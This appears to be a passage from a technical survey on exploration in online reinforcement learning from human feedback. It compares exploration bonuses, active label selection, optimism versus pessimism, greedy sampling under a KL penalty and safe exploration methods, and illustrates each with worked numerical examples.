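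Li and colleagues also propose a family of bonuses that provably favour responses the reference policy rarely gives. On ordinary prompts, the best of these raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 81.0% for a Mistral model and from 73.1% to 75.0% for a Llama model. The gain was larger on mathematics, where the researchers trained only on problems the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the share solved rose from 57.8% to 65.8% on OlympiadBench and from 23.2% to 29.5% on a 2025 competition. This fits the theory's prediction that exploration helps most when good responses are rare.

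### Bonuses that depend on past comparisons

XPO's bonus treats a response as familiar if the reference policy tends to write it, however many people have judged similar responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on the comparisons themselves. Their method, DEPO, uses the language model's internal activity to describe each response by 512 numbers. The difference between two responses is then a vector ψ, and the uncertainty about their reward gap is proportional to

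√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + the sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons.

Here V is a matrix that records which kinds of difference people have already judged, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small starting value.

Suppose responses differ only in length and tone, and λ is 1. People have judged 99 pairs that differ by one unit of length and three that differ by one unit of tone. V then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is √(1/100) = 0.1 for a new pair that differs by one unit of length and √(1/4) = 0.5 for one that differs by one unit of tone. As in UCB, the uncertainty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of trials, but here a trial (one judged pair) also reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs.

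DEPO adds this uncertainty b to the DPO reward of a sampled response, β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], and trains the policy to raise the logistic function of the total. How strongly training raises the response's probability depends on the slope of that function. For a response whose DPO reward has fallen to −2, the slope is 0.113 if b is 0.1 and 0.149 if b is 0.5. The bonus therefore protects responses that the policy has almost stopped producing, despite little evidence against them. For a response whose probability hasn't changed, the larger b slightly weakens this effect.

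Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with plain online DPO, XPO and POPO, an earlier bonus method. The first two columns below show results for a Llama model on AlpacaEval 2 and on held-out prompts similar to those used in training. The other columns show the share of easy and medium programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved in one attempt, after training on comparisons decided by running the programs.

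| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, held-out prompts | Easy programs | Medium programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5% | 57.6% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 58.4% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 62.5% | 18.8% |

The first two columns have reported margins of 0.5 to 0.7 points. DEPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is well outside these margins, but its lead over POPO on held-out prompts is not. On hard programs, the four methods scored between 8.7% and 9.7%.

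The theory adds less. With d numbers per response and T rounds, the exploration part of DEPO's regret grows at most like d√T in the worst case. If the comparisons vary by at least γ in every direction, Zhang and colleagues give a bound that grows like √(dT/γ) and present it as an improvement. But they also assume that ψ has a length of at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d, and the second bound is therefore no smaller than the first, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

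Theory and practice also differ on where the second response in each pair should come from. Xie and colleagues take it from the reference policy, because sampling both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring enough. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, sampling both from the current policy gave a slightly higher win rate and a much higher average reward. They suggest that a trained policy beats the reference policy too easily for the comparison to be informative.

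The need for exploration doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study preferences that may be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), in which case no reward function fits them. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, apart from the KL penalties. They prove that ordinary online sampling can again need exponentially many comparisons when β is small. To address this, they train a second policy to find opponents that reveal poorly explored comparisons.

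### When random choice does as well

Choosing questions carefully doesn't always help. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested several selection rules on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human answer to the one the rule rated most informative. Two rules used an ensemble of models, with either variance or Thompson sampling. Models trained on the labels these rules chose did not predict people's preferences significantly better than models trained on randomly chosen labels. Choosing the comparison with the least certain prediction didn't help either.

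Gleave and Irving then looked for the cause, using a reward model trained on all the data as the source of true preferences. The ensemble's variance was only weakly related to its actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that the members were too similar, because they all started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in their final layer and the data they received.

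*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from active selection in online DPO, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection made each round about 20 times slower and hardly changed win rates. It did keep a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on general benchmarks steady, whereas training on random pairs lowered that accuracy by almost 10 points on average, because some runs failed badly. However, the selection rule picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. In the five-model example, it would pick the clear win, so the result is only weak evidence about choosing by disagreement.

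The conflict between Gleave and Irving's result and the DeepMind result is harder to explain, because both experiments used an ensemble's variance, though they differed in several other ways.

| | Gleave and Irving | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | People | Simulated |
| Number of labels | 4,096 | Up to about 200,000 |
| Source of responses | Existing dataset | Current policy |
| Options for each label | 16 existing comparisons | 120 pairs of responses to one prompt |
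| Ensemble | Fine-tuned copies of one language model | 100 small networks with fixed random parts |

Gleave and Irving acknowledge that a fixed dataset may hide some of the benefit of active selection, since the learner can't create a more informative pair than the dataset contains. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that this benefit grew with the number of comparisons, so Gleave and Irving's 4,096 labels may also have been too few to show it. Similarity between ensemble members can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's 100 networks also share one pretrained model. The fixed random parts of those networks may have kept them different enough, but neither study varied these conditions one at a time.

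Whether needing fewer labels is worth the extra computation depends on who supplies them. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes per human comparison. At that rate, the 180,000 comparisons saved in the DeepMind experiment would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. When a language model supplies the labels, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments, making each round 20 times slower is much harder to justify.

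## When should a learner be optimistic, and when pessimistic?

Exploration methods raise the score of an uncertain response and robust methods lower it, even when both start from the same disagreement between reward models. In the earlier ensemble, eight of ten models give a response +1 and two give it −1, so its mean score is 0.6. Hahami and colleagues derive two scores that differ only in their signs:

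- optimistic score = β × ln(the average of exp(r/β))
- pessimistic score = −β × ln(the average of exp(−r/β))

With β = 1, the first formula gives 0.81 and the second gives 0.18. A rival response that all ten models score at 0.5 keeps that score under both formulas. An optimistic learner therefore picks the disputed response, and a pessimistic learner picks the rival.

The pessimistic score comes from an imagined adversary, while the optimistic one comes from averaging. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by exp(r/β), and a developer who doesn't know which model is right can average these weights over all ten. High scores then count for more, because the exponential function gets steeper as scores rise. In this example the optimistic score is 0.21 above the mean and the pessimistic one is 0.42 below it, because the two harsh models are much further from it than the other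 eight. If the models' scores were symmetric around the mean, the two adjustments would be equal.

### What decides the sign

A learner that keeps receiving feedback soon corrects its estimates of options it has overrated, but it may never retry those it has underrated. With a fixed dataset, it can correct neither mistake, and overrating does more damage because the learner tends to choose the options it overrates.

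Suppose each option's true value lies within w of its estimate, where w is larger for options with less evidence. A pessimistic learner picks the option with the highest lower bound, which is the estimate minus w. That option's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most 2w below its true value, so the chosen option is worse than the best one by at most twice the best option's w. Similar reasoning covers the other two rules.

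| Rule | Largest possible shortfall from the best option |
|---|---|
| Optimistic (highest upper end) | 2 × w of the chosen option |
| Pessimistic (highest lower end) | 2 × w of the best option |
| Greedy (highest estimate) | w of the chosen option + w of the best option |

Optimism has the most useful bound while feedback continues. Each time the learner picks an option, it gets more evidence about that option, so w shrinks and the same mistake can't go on for long. With fixed data, w never shrinks, and an optimistic learner may pick the option with the least evidence. The pessimistic bound depends only on how well the data cover the best option. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) makes the same point about whole policies. A method that doesn't allow for uncertainty in its estimates may need data about every policy to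 guarantee a good result, since it could overestimate any of them.

The usual rule is therefore to be pessimistic with fixed data and optimistic while feedback continues, but the choice also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a reliable reply pleases 60% of users, and an untested one pleases either 80% or 30%, with equal probability. Without feedback, the reliable reply is better because the untested one pleases only 55% on average. With feedback and 1,000 users, the developer can show the untested reply to the first 50. This loses 2.5 likes on average and almost certainly reveals whether the untested reply is better. If it is, the other 950 users provide 190 extra likes, so the average gain is 95. If a bad reply could injure someone, that gain would not justify the test.

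The first 50 users bear the burden of this test, and exploration can also burden some groups more than others. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) shows that the presence of a majority can lower the rewards a minority receives, and that in a certain sense no algorithm can always prevent this. When users are varied enough, a greedy learner sees enough different cases without exploring on purpose. Its regret is then nearly as low as any other method's, and the harm to the minority almost disappears.

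*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule in a single RLHF method, which can be set to be optimistic online or pessimistic offline. Training fits rewards to the comparisons as usual, but also favours reward functions with a high V online and a low V offline, where V is the best penalised reward that any policy could achieve if those rewards were correct. The rewards must average zero over the responses of a fixed policy. If this is the reference policy π₀, V equals β × KL(π₀ ‖ π), so the online version pushes the policy π away from the reference policy's typical responses and the offline version pulls it back towards them. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same choice between optimism and pessimism as a way to account for uncertainty about the reward, which standard RLHF neglects.

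Li and colleagues list this method among those whose bonus can fail to cause exploration, but the zero-average condition prevents training from raising V by adding a constant to every reward. In a simulated bandit problem, the optimistic version had slightly more regret than a greedy learner for the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. The pessimistic version avoided over-optimisation when Cen and colleagues trained three language models on a fixed set of science questions.

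### One cycle of exploring and deploying

A developer can use both signs in turn, exploring first and then choosing cautiously what to release. Of the three reply styles, C had the highest upper end, so the developer shows it to 20 more people, and 8 like it. C now has 11 likes from 25 verdicts, so its estimate is 0.44 and its interval is 0.44 ± 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56/25), or 0.44 ± 0.19.

| Style | Liked | Shown | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
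|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.91 |
| C | 11 | 25 | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.63 |

A still has the highest lower end, so it remains the robust choice for deployment. The test produced about four fewer likes than showing those 20 people A, which would have pleased about 12 of them. But the developer learned that C is very unlikely to please 80% of users, which the first five verdicts could not rule out. The largest regret from deploying A has fallen from 0.51 to 0.91 − 0.49 = 0.42, and it now comes from B.

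The test could have changed the decision. If 14 or more of the 20 people had liked C, its lower end would have risen above A's and the developer would have deployed C. If C really pleased 80% of users, there would have been a 91% chance of this result.

B now has the highest upper end, so it is the next style to test. It becomes the robust choice if at least 13 of the next 20 people like it, which is about the number its current estimate predicts. The developer should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping after a lucky run would make the new estimate too high. Until the results arrive, everyone outside the test can keep getting A.

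### Can a KL penalty replace both?

The strongest challenge to this rule is *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a learner with a KL penalty can achieve logarithmic regret without optimism or pessimism. After each comparison, the learner re-estimates the rewards and computes the best policy under the KL penalty, treating those estimates as correct. For the next comparison, it samples one response from that policy and the other from the reference policy. An ordinary greedy learner's regret, by contrast, can be proportional to T.

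Being greedy is different here because the best penalised policy is random, rather than always giving the top-scoring response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy gives every response at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy uses the three reply styles equally often and the learner uses the estimates in the table. With β = 0.5, the learner picks A 35% of the time, B 40% and C 25%, so it keeps learning about all three. With β = 0.01, it picks B 99.9% of the time and C about once in seven billion replies.

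The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors. In an ordinary bandit problem, a small error can switch the learner to the wrong option, which loses the full gap in reward between them. Under the penalty, a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly, and close to the optimum the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. In the earlier case of a long and a short response with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, misjudging the gap by 0.2 lowers the penalised score by 0.005, and misjudging it by 0.1 lowers it by 0.001. After t comparisons the squared error is about 1/t, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about ln T, so the total loss grows roughly in proportion to ln T.

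This regret is measured against the best penalised policy, which in that example gives the worse response 12% of the time. Those worse responses provide the exploration, and they don't count as regret because that policy gives them too. A developer who wants the better response every time would count them as losses.

The bound also contains a factor that Wu and colleagues state as exp(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, trace the full proof and find a factor of exp(2/β)/β for Bradley–Terry preferences, which is 109 and 4.9 billion at the same values of β. With a factor this large, regret can grow logarithmically and still be enormous over any realistic number of comparisons, so the result is consistent with Xie and colleagues' proof that online DPO can need exponentially many comparisons when β is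 small.

The proof assumes that one of a finite list of candidate reward functions is exactly right, and that the reference policy is random. Its guarantee doesn't help find good responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a million and β is 0.5, the best penalised policy gives it at most about seven times in a million, so a learner that never finds it can still have almost no regret by this measure.

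For fixed data, Wu and colleagues prove that a greedy learner also doesn't need pessimism, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy. But the data must cover the responses the reference policy produces. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to the largest ratio of the reference policy's probability of producing a pair of responses to that pair's frequency in the data. If a public dataset lacks some of the reference policy's responses, this ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

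Earlier bounds grew with the eluder dimension d, which measures how often new cases can surprise a learner that has fitted all the old ones. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound for the greedy learner that doesn't depend on d. Ignoring constants, it is lower than the optimistic learner's bound when exp(2/β) × ln T is less than d, where β is the strength of the penalty and T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, exp(2/β) × ln T is 68 for β = 1, about 500 for β = 0.5 and 4.5 billion for β = 0.1. The greedy learner therefore has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong or the reward is complicated, and the optimistic learner does when the penalty is weak.

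Results from small simulations are broadly consistent with this. In a problem with three situations and three actions, the greedy learner had much less regret than an optimistic one under strong and moderate penalties, but more under weak ones. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that optimism did slightly better even with β = 1, but they used a different problem and milder forms of optimism, and neither study trained a language model.

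The result also depends on the type of penalty. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends logarithmic regret to a family of other penalties, but with an optimism bonus. It also proposes a method that explores according to how sensitive the best policy is to changes in the reward, which avoids computing an uncertainty bonus, a computationally demanding step. The paper's theory covers the mixture of chi-squared and KL that χPO uses, but not the pure chi-squared penalty, which can reduce a response's probability to zero.

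Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that logarithmic regret understates how well greedy training works. Matching the best penalised policy requires getting every probability right, but many developers only need the reward model to rank the best response first. Kang proves that, by that measure, the greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. With fixed data from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The reason is similar to the one for equal allocation in pure exploration, where every option keeps getting a fixed share of the trials.

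In a simulation with six possible responses, the greedy learner's top choice was almost always right well before the hundredth comparison. Kang selected a problem in which the best response always led by at least 0.27, because the theorem requires a clear margin under every candidate reward function. This condition is hard to meet for language models, since there is usually another wording almost as good as the best one. Kang's measure also does not count the quality of the responses people judge along the way, which the learner still draws at random, so the approach suits a labelling campaign better than a live service.

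### When exploration can do harm

A learner gets feedback on its mistakes, but sometimes too late to undo the damage. A rater who sees a wrong drug dose just marks it as wrong, and the simulated raters in the DeepMind experiment could not be harmed at all. But a patient who sees the wrong dose may take the drug, and a program that tries an unfamiliar command on a live system may delete files that nobody can restore.

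Safe exploration methods treat reward and safety as separate unknowns. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) allows poor performance during learning but requires the learner to stay within a safety limit in every episode. The learner can then be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about danger at the same time.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a rover on Mars that doesn't know which places are scientifically valuable or which are safe. It starts in a small area known to be safe and works outwards:

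1. It calculates a lower bound on the safety of each place, using its measurements and a known limit on how quickly safety can change with distance.
2. It adds a place to its safe area only if the lower bound is high enough and it can both get there and return safely.
3. It travels within this area to the place on the edge where its uncertainty is greatest, takes a measurement and updates the bounds.
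4. Once its uncertainty is low enough, it looks for the most valuable places inside the safe area, using upper bounds on their value.

Suppose the safety score must be at least 0, the lower bound at the rover's position is 5, and the score can change by at most 2 per metre. A place 2 metres away has a score of at least 5 − 4 = 1, so the rover may go there. A place 3 metres away could have a score as low as −1, so the rover must first take more measurements closer to it. On grid worlds and real Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe places as an earlier method and never violated the safety limit.

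This caution limits exploration. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that a learner restricted to safe policies can't discover safe regions that are cut off from its starting area. If the best site lies across a ravine, the rover will never reach it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make exploration less conservative with a separate exploring policy that uses optimistic estimates of both reward and safety cost. But if those estimates understate the cost, the learner may exceed its safety limit.

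Wendl and colleagues instead let the learner explore until it needs a fallback, which is an existing policy that performs poorly but is known to be safe. Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback. If the safety budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the estimate is 3, it may take the action. If the estimate is 5, it must switch to the fallback. (The full calculation discounts later costs.)

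The learner practises in a simulation that ends whenever the fallback would take over. It then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would earn, so it has a reason to look for safe behaviour that earns more. Wendl and colleagues prove that the learner stays within its budget with high probability throughout training, and they tested the method in simulation and on real hardware.

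These guarantees come from robotics and control, and some of their assumptions are hard to meet with language. The rover's guarantee assumes that nearby places are about equally safe, but changing one digit in a drug dose can turn a safe reply into a lethal one. A fallback is easier to supply, since a chatbot can decline to answer or refer the user to a person. But the proof requires the fallback to be safe wherever the learner starts, and declining to answer isn't safe when the user describes a heart attack.
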